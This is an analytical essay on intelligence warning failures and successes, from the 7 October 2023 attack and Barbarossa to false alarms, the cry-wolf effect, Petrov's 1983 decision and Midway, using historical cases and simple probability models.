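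Sami Turgeman, another retired general, led a review of how well the army had investigated itself. The review identified further signs, from the year before the attack, that the army had not fully addressed. These included changes that helped Hamas fire heavier rocket barrages, attack observation posts with drones and breach the barrier. The newspaper columnist Alex Nahumson complains that Halevi and the General Staff never faced an independent inquiry like those into the Gaza Division and Southern Command.

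Numa's panel may answer some of these questions, but it had apparently published no report by early December 2026. In July Numa said publicly that he was still investigating why the army failed to understand plans "placed at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). He also criticised units that expected speech-to-text software to replace listeners who understood Arabic and its culture. His mandate covers only the army, so he cannot settle what Netanyahu knew.

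A state commission of inquiry could question politicians as well as soldiers, but Israel does not yet have one. Netanyahu long opposed the idea and instead proposed a commission whose members would be chosen by politicians. In September 2026 the High Court put off deciding whether to require a state commission and gave the government until 15 January to explain its plans, according to the news site IsraelInfo (2026). Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports that a newly elected parliament gave preliminary approval to a bill to create a state commission on 25 November, by 65 votes to 50. The bill needs three more readings. It would give the commission a year from its establishment to publish an interim report, so the first findings may not appear until late 2027 or after.

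## Deception and denial

Much of the noise before Pearl Harbor was accidental. Nobody planted the seven false submarine reports to mislead the US Navy, for example. But an adversary who knows it is being watched can also make noise on purpose. Some of the evidence that Hamas wanted calm came from Hamas itself. In *Stratagem*, a study of deception in modern war, Whaley (1969) criticises Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise because noise can be deliberate. He argues that an analyst who blames every contradiction in the evidence on chance invites a deceiver to supply more of them.

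### Hiding, confusing and misleading

Denial means hiding true signals, for example by camouflage or radio silence. Deception means giving the observer false or misleading ones. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) divides deception into two types. "A-type" deception increases ambiguity, so the victim sees several plausible dangers and cannot choose between them. "M-type" deception misleads by making one wrong possibility convincing. A US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists draws much the same distinction.

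The Allies used both deception and denial before they landed in Normandy in June 1944. Under a plan called Bodyguard, they threatened invasions at points from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean, which helped to keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans. Another plan, Fortitude South, presented the Normandy landing as a preliminary to a larger one at the Pas de Calais. Strong German forces waited there for six weeks after the Normandy landing.

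A simplified example shows how each method affects the evidence. A defender has to guess whether an enemy will land on a northern or a southern beach. If the enemy takes no precautions, landing craft gather opposite the northern beach before 80 per cent of northern landings and 10 per cent of southern ones. Seeing craft gather there therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 8 (80 divided by 10) in favour of a northern landing.

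| What the enemy does | Chance of seeing craft in the north if the landing will be there | Chance of seeing craft in the north if the landing will be in the south | Likelihood ratio in favour of the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no precautions | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Hides the craft (denial) | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Gathers craft opposite both beaches (A-type) | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Gathers craft opposite the wrong beach (M-type) | 10% | 80% | 1/8 |

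Denial and A-type deception both make the sighting worthless. The defender may relax if the craft are out of sight, but if he sees them opposite both beaches, he has to split his forces or wait for better information. M-type deception does more damage. Its aim, in Whaley's words, is to make the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". A defender who began with even odds and still trusts the old ratio of 8 becomes 89 per cent sure of the wrong beach, and would have done better with no intelligence at all.

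In practice the two types overlap. Daniel and Herbig note that a plan to mislead the enemy often ends up only confusing them, because a careful commander keeps some troops for other possibilities. In 1944, for example, German forces concentrated around Calais but stretched from Belgium to Cherbourg.

### Barbarossa and the missing ultimatum

Whaley counts 123 of Germany's 205 divisions on the Soviet front when the invasion began on 22 June 1941. Germany could not hide an army of that size, so it presented the build-up as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. Hitler had abandoned that invasion in September 1940 but kept up the pretence, which the British believed for more than a year.

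Azar Gat's article for INSS describes two of Stalin's own explanations for the German troops. They might be there to put pressure on him in a dispute over Eastern Europe, especially Romania and its oil, or because Germany feared a Soviet attack. Stalin tried to remove both causes by sending Germany more raw materials and banning patrols across the border.

The belief most useful to Germany was that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before he attacked. He had made demands before moving against Czechoslovakia and Poland, and well-informed people in many countries expected him to do so again. According to Daniel and colleagues, this expectation seems to have begun as ordinary international rumour, which Hitler noticed and then encouraged.

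Stalin expected Hitler to present a list of demands before attacking. An ultimatum needs an army behind it, so Stalin could expect a large build-up whether Hitler wanted concessions or war, and he learned little from the arrival of more divisions at the border. As long as no demands came, he could think that he still had time to negotiate or mobilise. American and Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake in 1990, when they took the Iraqi army on Kuwait's border for a bargaining move over an oil field.

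German secrecy was poor by the time Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and dozens of clues had reached Moscow. Stalin was on guard against deception by Germany's enemies rather than by Germany, and he apparently dismissed the clues as attempts to draw him into the war. That suspicion was a fair reason to discount warnings from London, since Britain badly needed the Soviet Union on its side, but it did not justify discounting his own agents, one of whom he threatened to silence permanently.

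It is uncertain how much the German deception plan influenced Stalin. He feared Hitler and wanted time to rebuild the army he had purged in 1937 and 1938, so he might have kept hoping for an ultimatum even without the plan.

### Routine exercises and a show of calm

Egypt's army was too large to hide, but its yearly exercises gave the mobilisation of October 1973 a believable cover. Israeli intelligence believed the mobilisation was another exercise, despite knowing that the Soviet Union had used exercises as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

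Each time an army mobilises without attacking, its next mobilisation becomes weaker evidence of war. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that an army always mobilises in the week it attacks, and that it attacks in one week out of 1,000. If it has mobilised without attacking only once in the past ten years, the next mobilisation raises the probability of war that week to about 34 per cent. If it has done so 20 times, an identical mobilisation raises the probability to only about 2.5 per cent.

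Egypt's yearly exercises began as ordinary training before President Sadat decided on the 1973 war, so his planners could use a routine that already existed. Germany created one more deliberately in early 1942 by gradually increasing its jamming of British coastal radar. The operators got used to the interference and did not realise that their radar had become almost useless. Two German battleships then sailed through the English Channel undetected.

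Hamas let Israel see much of its preparation, but it disguised its intention. It broadcast drills of a border incursion and produced a television series, *The Free Fist*, with scenes much like those of 7 October. Israeli analysts thought the drills were mainly meant to keep Hamas's fighters ready and motivated. Zitun, in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, reports the army's finding that the group publicly sought a ceasefire while it prepared to attack. It revived the riots along the border fence in the last month as a ruse, then kept the border completely quiet for the final 24 hours. It had also stayed out of a round of fighting in May 2023. Some reports add that Hamas talked of avoiding war on lines it expected Israel to monitor, and passed Israel information about a rival armed group.

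Some of this may not have been deception. The Covid-19 pandemic delayed the attack by about two years, and Israel found the lull reassuring. Staying out of the fighting in May also saved men and weapons, which Hamas would have wanted to do even if it had not been trying to deceive Israel. The Israeli army also has a motive to stress Hamas's cunning, since being outwitted is less embarrassing than ignoring an attack plan in its own files.

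Stalin expected an ultimatum, Israeli officers in 1973 expected an exercise, and their successors in 2023 expected Hamas to bargain. In each case the attacker strengthened a belief the victim already held. Daniel and colleagues found many more successful deceptions of this kind than ones that changed the victim's mind. Reinforcing a belief takes less effort than changing it, because the victim explains away the contrary evidence.

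Changing an enemy's belief takes stronger evidence than confirming it. In 1943 Sicily was the obvious next target for the Allies, so British officers planted a corpse carrying false plans to attack Sardinia and let the Germans find it. Hitler changed his orders after reading the German report on the papers. But another British scheme that year, Cockade, failed to convince the Germans that an invasion of France was coming, because they judged the forces in Britain too small for one. For a later deception, Fortitude, the British pretended to have about twice the 35 to 40 divisions available.

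### Whaley's count of deceptions and surprises

Whaley tried to measure how often deception and surprise go together. He searched the published histories of 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 for every case in which strategic surprise, strategic deception or both opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. He counted an operation as a surprise if the victim had not predicted it, and as a deception if the attacker had meant to mislead, whether or not it worked. He found 68 cases and tabulated 67 of them:

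- 49 involved both deception and surprise.
- 11 involved surprise without deception.
- 7 involved deception without surprise.

Deception ended in surprise in 49 of 56 cases, or about 88 per cent. Some fairly specific warning existed in every case, which suggests that deceivers succeed more by obscuring the meaning of leaks than by preventing them.

Whaley's 88 per cent success rate is probably too high. A deception that the victim never noticed, or that the attacker dropped when it failed, leaves little trace in published histories. Whaley finished his research before the British and American governments began opening their files on wartime deception, and Cockade is not on his list of cases. If he missed 40 failures of this kind, the success rate would fall to 51 per cent.

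His search method also favoured finding a link between deception and surprise. Only six cases were already labelled as deceptions when he found them. About halfway through, he adopted the rule of looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported a surprise, but he had no such rule for attacks that surprised nobody.

Testing whether deception increases the chance of surprise also requires the rate of surprise among attacks without deception. Whaley had 11 cases of surprise without deception but no full count of attacks with neither. He believed that most battles since 1914 had been direct assaults on a single obvious goal. If he was right, attacks with deception probably achieved surprise much more often than attacks without it. Deception may not explain the whole difference, since an attacker with time to plan a deception also has time to guard secrets and choose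 a good moment.

### When a deceiver uses up a trusted source

Deceivers have to decide when to lie. A double agent, whom one side trusts and the other controls, may be able to tell only one important lie before the side that trusts him finds out. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treats double agents, broken codes, new weapons and established routines as the same kind of resource. Using one now risks losing it, and it may be more valuable later.

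Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to computer attacks and give a convenient version of it. Each period has its own stakes, which the deceiver learns only when the period arrives. He picks a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The model needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the stakes in a given period reach the threshold.
- *G* is the average gain when he uses the resource.
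- *S* is the chance that the resource survives being used.
- *P* is the chance that it survives a period in which he leaves it alone.
- *w* is the value today of one unit of gain in the next period.
- *V* is the total value of the resource.

If he uses the resource, he gets *G* now and keeps a resource worth *V* with probability *S*. If he waits, he keeps it with probability *P*. This gives:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

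Solving for *V*:

V = pG ÷ [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Suppose a double agent has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the enemy's trust through a year of honest reports, but only a 10 per cent chance after a lie. Let *w* be 0.9. The next table gives *V* when the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and when they are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. In the second case, a few occasions matter far more than the rest.

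| When the agent lies | Value with stakes of 1 to 6 | Value with stakes of 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 3.8 | 11.5 |
| At the five highest stakes | 4.1 | 12.8 |
| At the four highest | 4.3 | 14.3 |
| At the three highest | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| At the two highest | 3.7 | 16.3 |
| Only at the highest | 2.6 | 13.9 |

With stakes of 1 to 6, the deceiver does best if the agent lies in four years out of six. With the more uneven stakes, the agent should lie in only two years out of six, when the stakes are 16 or 32. Waiting for 32 is a mistake because the enemy may discover the agent first. War probably resembles the uneven case, since one invasion can matter more than years of minor operations.

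The model also shows why a source's good record can mislead. Suppose an intelligence service thinks an agent is 80 per cent likely to be honest, and he then sends 20 accurate reports on minor matters. If the enemy controlled him and followed the model, he would send the same 20 reports, so the service should still put his honesty at 80 per cent. If a controlled agent were instead likely to lie in one minor report out of ten, the 20 accurate reports would raise the figure to about 97 per cent. The record shows that the agent has access to real secrets, but it is little help in predicting what he will do on the eve of an invasion.

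Axelrod concludes that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent's actions just when the stakes become large. He adds that better observation technology may actually increase the scope for deception. One likely reason is that people trust instruments that have been right many times.

The model assumes a patient deceiver whose stakes vary. Someone who steals credit card numbers gains about the same from each theft, so he should use his method at once and keep using it. A long honest record therefore does more to rule out this kind of deceiver than the patient kind.

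### Catching a deception and the price of trying

A deceiver has to control what the victim sees, so the victim's best check is a channel the deceiver doesn't control. During the Second World War, the British turned Germany's whole network of spies in Britain into double agents. The agents confirmed one another's stories, but the same British officers supplied all of them. Germany did the same to the Allies in the Netherlands, where it ran all of their agents for several years. Deception was harder and less predictable in the Mediterranean, where some German agents remained free.

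The Germans were slow to suspect their agents in Britain partly because they had few other sources. The spymasters' pay also depended on how well their agents performed, which gave them a reason to overlook the agents' mistakes. An agency can remove that incentive by having someone else judge whether a source is honest.

Checking the details of a story gives only limited protection against deception. One expert on deception estimated that a cover story should be 80 to 90 per cent true, so the victim can confirm most of it and still be wrong about the part that matters.

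A sign of peaceful intent is better evidence if giving it would hurt an enemy who plans to attack more than one who doesn't. Hamas's restraint in May 2023 did not meet this condition, because a group that had given up on war would have stayed out of the fighting, and so would a group saving its strength for October. Disbanding its assault battalions would have been better evidence, because Hamas could not have done that and still carried out the attack.

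Analysts can also ask what else they would see if the innocent explanation were true. If Germany had been about to invade Britain in June 1941, its army should have been moving towards the Channel, but it had 38 divisions in the west and more than three times as many in the east. Analysts can make this check without a secret source, but they have to take the cover story seriously enough to work out what it implies.

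Whaley suggests using the enemy's fakes to infer what the enemy wants analysts to believe. He noticed that when analysts identified a dummy tank or a false camp, they simply removed it from their maps, and he found no case in which anyone had mapped the fakes for this purpose. A cluster of false camps in one place is a reason to look harder at other places.

Deception is still hard to detect. Whaley concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception. The British fell for Hitler's pretended invasion while becoming experts in deception themselves. Richards Heuer argues, in the collection by Daniel and colleagues, that even people told to expect deception tend to stick with their first idea.

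Suspicion weakens true signals as well as false ones. In the two-beach example, craft in the north had a likelihood ratio of 8 when the defender trusted what he saw. If he thinks there is a one in five chance that the enemy is using M-type deception, the ratio falls to 2.75. If he thinks the chance is one in two, it falls to 1, and he learns nothing even from an accurate sighting.

Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten intelligence windfalls, such as captured plans, five genuine and five planted. The victims believed all five plants and rejected four of the five genuine windfalls as too good to be true. They therefore judged only one of the ten correctly, whereas random guessing would average five. Ten cases are very few, and historians are more likely to remember a windfall that fooled somebody. Still, the pattern fits the idea that deceivers work to make their plants plausible, whereas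 a real leak can look absurd.

A defender can limit the damage from deception by doubting particular channels instead of warnings in general. The enemy knows that his landing craft are visible from the coast and can use them to mislead, so the defender should discount sightings of them. The defender has less reason to discount an intercepted order for fuel if the enemy doesn't know his messages can be read. Stalin applied the same suspicion to British diplomats, his own spies and the German divisions on his border, although no single deceiver controlled all three.

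## False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Even without deception, a government can learn to distrust its warnings. Attacks are rare, so even a service with a sensible threshold for warning will issue mostly false alarms. People who have responded to several false alarms may respond less to the next alert, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Admiral Stark worried about this in 1941, and in 1973 Eli Zeira mentioned an agent's earlier false predictions when he relayed a correct one.

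How often a service should warn depends partly on the size of the cry-wolf effect. If each false alarm greatly weakens the response to later warnings, it does harm beyond the wasted response, and the service should warn less often. If the effect is small, fear of crying wolf is mostly a bad reason to withhold a warning.

### How a false alarm affects the next warning

The most familiar harm from false alarms is that people stop trusting the source. The evacuation siren in Carnation, a small American town below a dam, has repeatedly given false alarms. One resident told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore," and said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

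It is reasonable to trust a siren somewhat less after a false alarm. Suppose the townspeople think the siren is equally likely to be a good one, with half its alarms real, or a poor one, with only one in 100 real. The chance that the next alarm is real is then about 26 per cent. It falls to 17 per cent after one false alarm and below 3 per cent after five. But if leaving takes an hour and staying could be fatal, even a 3 per cent chance is a good reason to leave.

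People can also tire of the time and money that responding takes, even if they fully trust the source. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. Ministers who have paid for one needless mobilisation may likewise hesitate to pay for another.

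Repeated alarms can change what people consider normal. Ynetnews reports that on the eve of 7 October, Israeli officers believed the reports they received but thought they meant little, mainly because similar things had happened before. That reasoning is partly sound, but it fails when nobody checks whether the earlier episodes were harmless.

### Evidence from the laboratory and from tornadoes

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in a long series of experiments, collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the basic design, he told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them with another. He measured their fear by bodily signs such as heart rate, and it was generally weaker the second time. This is good evidence that people fear a threat less after it has been cancelled once, but weaker evidence about behaviour, because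 someone can fear a siren less and still take shelter.

Tornado warnings allow a test outside the laboratory. Weather researchers use the false-alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings not followed by an event. The false-alarm *rate*, used earlier for the radio service, is the share of quiet weeks that bring an alert. That service had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent but a ratio of 98 per cent. The ratio for American tornado warnings is about 75 per cent.

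*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado) was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more than an otherwise similar one elsewhere. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that warning of more tornadoes would not reduce casualties if it meant more false alarms, because the two effects would roughly cancel out. Similarly, in Japan's 2018 floods, municipalities that had had more frequent false alarms suffered more casualties and greater losses.

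Casualty figures do not show what people did when they heard the warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone, usually within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county. People in counties with higher official false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. An increase of ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action.

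Yet these people hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. About 65 per cent rated their frequency at one or two on a scale of ten, although the official ratio was above 50 per cent in most of the areas. The official ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and their ratings did not predict whether they took shelter. It is hard to see how false alarms could make people ignore sirens if people misjudge how common they are. Past false alarms may influence people who can't estimate their frequency, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects sheltering. The interviews covered only 17 events, so there were at most 17 official ratios to compare, and only 11 per cent of the households in the sample responded.

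Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. Participants guessed that about 39 per cent of local tornado warnings were false, but the average in their counties was about 87 per cent. A county's official false-alarm ratio did not predict whether participants had acted on a past warning. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also remember the false ones. After a false alarm, participants mostly felt relief and gratitude. About 58 per cent said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess it.

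Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, in southern Japan, for *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*. They too found no relationship between the actual and perceived false alarm ratios. But residents who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, and this effect was weaker among those who felt positive about a false alarm.

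### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things. Breznitz measured fear, Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, and the surveys asked people what they remembered doing. The remedy also depends on whether the actual or the perceived false alarm ratio weakens the response. If it is the actual ratio, forecasters need to issue fewer false alarms, but if it is the perceived ratio, they could change people's impressions without changing the forecasts.

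The public and the weather service also disagree about what a false alarm is. Officially, a tornado warning is false if the tornado misses the warned area. Of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, 41 per cent described a false alarm as a justified warning of something that then did not happen, and 35 per cent as a warning given without good cause. Most of the Kyushu residents counted a flood warning as correct if the river merely reached a dangerous level. Many official false alarms may therefore not have seemed false to the people who heard them.

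A lack of variation in false-alarm ratios could also hide an effect. About 30 per cent of the participants in the study by Lim and colleagues lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false, and most of the other counties had high ratios too. A survey of this kind can't show how people would behave if most warnings were right.

Summaries of the research also disagree. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act early. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, conclude that false alarms generally do not weaken the response as long as people understand the basis for the warning. The casualty studies are the best evidence that the effect exists outside the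 laboratory, but their estimates are far from a collapse in the response, and most people in places with many false alarms evidently still take some action.

### Fewer false alarms or better information?

An experiment avoids the problem that counties differ in other ways. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent. A computer advised some students when to salt. The probability of frost that triggered this advice differed between groups, which changed the share of false alarms. Some groups also saw the probability itself.

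*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the detailed results for the 354 students in the analysis. The costs below are averages calculated from the chance of frost, so luck does not affect them.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Share of its advice to salt that was a false alarm | Average cost per night with advice only | Average cost per night with advice and probability |
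|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students with no advice averaged $1,084, the same as those whose advice had the most false alarms, so that advice was useless on its own. But cutting false alarms from 64 to 60 per cent made no significant difference to the students' decisions or to how closely they followed the advice. Telling them the probability improved both. All four groups with advice alone did worse than someone who salted every night for $1,000, which shows how often they took the risk of not salting.

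The students risked very little, and the share of false alarms varied only between 53 and 68 per cent. The share can be far higher for warnings of war, and a minister who has seen fifty false alarms may not react as calmly as a student who has seen five.

### The Israeli alert of spring 1973

Israel received reports in the spring of 1973 that Egypt was about to attack. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, was less confident, and the army raised its readiness in an alert called Blue-White. No attack came, and the army stood down in August, two months before the war.

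Histories of the war often blame this alert for the complacency that followed. Three days before the war, Aryeh Shalev reminded the prime minister that his service had been right in May, which gives this view some support. In this case, the false alarm seems to have encouraged complacency by raising trust in the people who had dismissed it. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because Zeira and Shalev would have reached the same conclusion from the Concept anyway.

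The alert also had a lasting benefit, which should be weighed against the lost vigilance. As part of the alert, the army moved the camp of a reserve armoured brigade, the 179th, closer to the Golan Heights. In early October, the army also sent the 7th Armoured Brigade to the Golan, which raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. In an article for INSS, Azar Gat credits these two moves with saving the Golan. The first had already happened by October, so it did not depend on anyone believing the next warning.

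### A Soviet false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket exhaust.

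Petrov could not be certain, and the good outcome does not prove that his decision was sound, but he had good reasons for it at the time, including one from a separate set of instruments. Zeira, by contrast, refused to use the listening devices that could have tested his belief.

The responses available to the two men also had very different consequences. A partial call-up of Israeli reservists would have been expensive but reversible. A Soviet nuclear launch would have killed millions of people and brought retaliation, so justifying it required far stronger evidence than five marks on a screen. Distrust of a warning system is most dangerous when it stops people from taking a cheap precaution, and it is most useful when the response can't be undone.

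### The warning paradox

Hamas reportedly planned to attack Israel on the eve of Passover in April 2023, but called off the attack after noticing changes in the deployment of Israeli forces and suspecting that it had informers in its ranks. The Israeli army then dismissed the episode as a false alarm. If the reports are right, this was a case of the warning paradox, in which a warning that helps prevent an attack looks false.

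Meteorologists can count their false alarms fairly well because a tornado warning does not affect the tornado. Intelligence services can't do the same, because an enemy may respond to an alert. When a quiet week follows an alert, the record looks the same whether the enemy never planned an attack, cancelled one because of the alert, or postponed it for some other reason.

Such a record can lead to a bad decision. In the radio service example, 90 of the 5,085 alerts come before a planned attack, or about 1.8 per cent. If the neighbour cancels half of those attacks when it sees the government respond, the figure appears to be 0.9 per cent. That is just below the level at which a response is worthwhile, so an official who trusts the record will recommend ignoring the alerts. The neighbour would then have no reason to cancel, and all 90 attacks would go ahead against an unprepared country.

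The paradox also gives an analyst whose predictions never come true a convenient excuse, since he can always claim to have frightened the enemy off. To support that claim, he needs evidence that the enemy had a plan, saw the response and changed the plan because of it. Captured documents and prisoners can provide this, though often years later. In the meantime, an intelligence service can record such cases as unresolved instead of false. It can also check whether the enemy has undone its preparations. Egypt had not fully undone its own after the spring scare of 1973.

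An attack that is called off may only have been delayed. Hamas attacked six months after Passover. If the spring alert did stop an attack, Israel had those six months to find out what Hamas had been planning, but the army saw no reason to look because it believed nothing had been planned.

### Reducing the damage

Graded alerts replace a single alarm with several levels, each tied to its own precautions, from cancelling leave to calling up the reserves. Most false alarms then happen at the lower levels, where they do little harm, and a government can take precautions without anyone having to claim that war is certain.

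An alert level that never changes soon becomes meaningless. From 2002 to 2011 the United States published a five-colour terrorism alert, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. A yellow alert gave citizens no reason to do anything they had not done the day before. Each level needs specific actions and a date on which it expires unless someone renews it. Officials may also choose a middle level to avoid a decision, and an enemy that learns the system can try to keep its preparations just below the threshold for the next level.

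Stating the probability has better experimental support, although it may lead people to under-react to rare dangers. In another of LeClerc's road-salting experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 17 per cent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw that figure salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. A minister might react the same way to a 1.8 per cent chance of war. LeClerc suggests also saying how many times likelier than usual the event is, here 18 times, though he warns that such comparisons can make people too cautious. An analyst could give both figures and let the minister weigh them against the cost of each precaution.

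Explaining false alarms afterwards is a popular proposal, but it has less evidence behind it. In June 2026, Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated hundreds of people from the coast because forecasts showed a dangerous swell. The waves were extreme but did little damage, and critics called the evacuation an overreaction. Eaves and colleagues recommend public reviews after such events, like those California requires, and the UCL Warning Research Centre also expects openness to reduce scepticism. People might plausibly think better of an alarm once they know the reason for it, but in the American interviews, how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took shelter.

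Intelligence services may reveal a source if they fully explain a false alarm in public. They can still explain it in private to the ministers and commanders who had to act, whose response to the next warning matters most.

The simplest remedy is to choose precautions that can be repeated without much disruption. Weather forecasters can warn only the area in a storm's path instead of whole counties, so fewer people have to stop work. An army can move a brigade's camp once and benefit for years, or have its soldiers awake and armed at first light. Gat points out that on 7 October 2023 the forces on the Gaza border were not even under a standard "alert at dawn". Soldiers who stood to at dawn every day would have been ready for the 6.30 attack whether or not their commanders believed the signs from the night before. Because the routine never varied, Hamas could have learned nothing from it about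 what Israel had overheard.

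## Warnings that succeeded and what set them apart

Scholars of strategic surprise have mostly studied failures, but failures alone can't show what causes them. Superiors may have brushed aside dissenting analysts before every famous surprise, but that explains very little if they also did so before attacks that governments foresaw. In *Roundtable 10-15* (2018), Jervis, Dahl and colleagues review a book that compares successes with failures, and they regard the lack of such comparisons elsewhere as a serious gap. Jervis admits that he urged others to study both but did not do so himself. In Watson Institute's *By deconstructing past military outcomes, Rose McDermott’s book offers prescriptions* (2017), Rose McDermott, one of the book's two authors, adds a practical reason to study successes. She thinks American reformers respond to a failure by throwing out even the methods that work.

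### Grading a warning in three parts

Ikani grades the analysis of the threat, the communication of the warning, and the political response separately. The five grades are full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure.

One of her cases is Russia's interference in the 2016 American presidential election. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group called Cozy Bear, and in 2015 it alerted the Americans to what the group was doing. That September an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's governing body, and asked for its cybersecurity team. It had none, so the operator put him through to the help desk. An employee who took a later call doubted that the caller worked for the FBI and wrote a short, unalarming memo. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016. In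 July WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails, and in August the CIA told the White House that President Putin had ordered an operation to damage Hillary Clinton's campaign.

| Part of the warning | Ikani's grade | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Full success | The agencies knew of the intrusions early and blamed the right group |
| Process | Significant failure | The warning took months to reach people who could act on it |
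| Political response | Moderate success or failure | The White House believed the warning but debated its options without choosing one |

The first grade looks generous. The agencies had discovered a theft and identified the thief, but spies often steal political documents without publishing them. By Ikani's timeline, the White House heard about the plan to damage Clinton only after the emails had appeared. The agencies gave good warning of espionage but were late to warn of an influence campaign, so the grade depends on which they were supposed to predict.

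In Ikani's scheme, leaders can earn a good political grade without agreeing with a warning, as long as they take it seriously and dismiss it only on its merits. This makes the scheme fairer to officials than judging them just by whether the attack succeeded.

### How the US Navy foresaw the attack on Midway

In the spring of 1942, the Japanese navy planned to seize Midway, an atoll about 1,300 miles north-west of Honolulu, and to sink the American carriers that came to defend it. Station Hypo, the US Navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii, had intensified its work on the main Japanese naval code after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The unit's commander, Joseph Rochefort, felt personally responsible for having missed that attack, according to the National WWII Museum.

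Station HYPO could still read only a small part of what it intercepted. But by spring its daily assessments pointed to a large operation in the central Pacific and the Aleutian Islands, according to *The Battle of Midway* (2025), from a history website named after the unit. Japanese messages gave the target as "AF", a position on a secret map grid, and the codebreakers reconstructed enough of the grid to conclude that AF was Midway.

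Colleagues in Washington were not convinced that the Japanese code name "AF" meant Midway, so Rochefort's unit devised a test. The Navy told the Midway garrison by undersea cable, which Japan could not tap, to announce over ordinary radio that its water-distilling plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, the Americans intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of fresh water.

This was far better evidence than another month of listening would probably have produced. Suppose, with invented figures, that the codebreakers were already 70 per cent sure that AF meant Midway. If they were right, there was perhaps an even chance that Japan would hear the announcement, repeat it and have its message read. If they were wrong, the chance of seeing such a report about AF was perhaps one in 100. The report would raise their confidence to over 99 per cent. Without a report, it would have fallen only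 to about 54 per cent, because Japan might not have been listening. The test settled what AF meant but could not prove that the Japanese messages were genuine, although Japan had little reason to plant false ones in a code it believed secure.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, accepted the warning and staked most of his fleet on it. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) describes how Nimitz recalled one carrier force from the South Pacific, refuelled it at Pearl Harbor and sent it towards Midway on 28 May. Repair crews finished patching up a third carrier, the *Yorktown*, two days later. Safford writes that Rochefort and his colleagues had "stuck their necks out a mile". On 4 June the American carriers were waiting north-east of the atoll. Japan lost four carriers in the battle and the United States lost one.

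Nimitz had several reasons to believe the codebreakers before Midway. Their forecast of a Japanese move towards New Guinea had been right a month earlier. He had also kept Edwin Layton as his intelligence officer, despite the failure at Pearl Harbor, and Layton brought him Rochefort's findings directly. When Nimitz demanded a definite forecast, Layton gave him the date, hour and bearing at which American aircraft would first sight the Japanese carriers, and was only slightly wrong.

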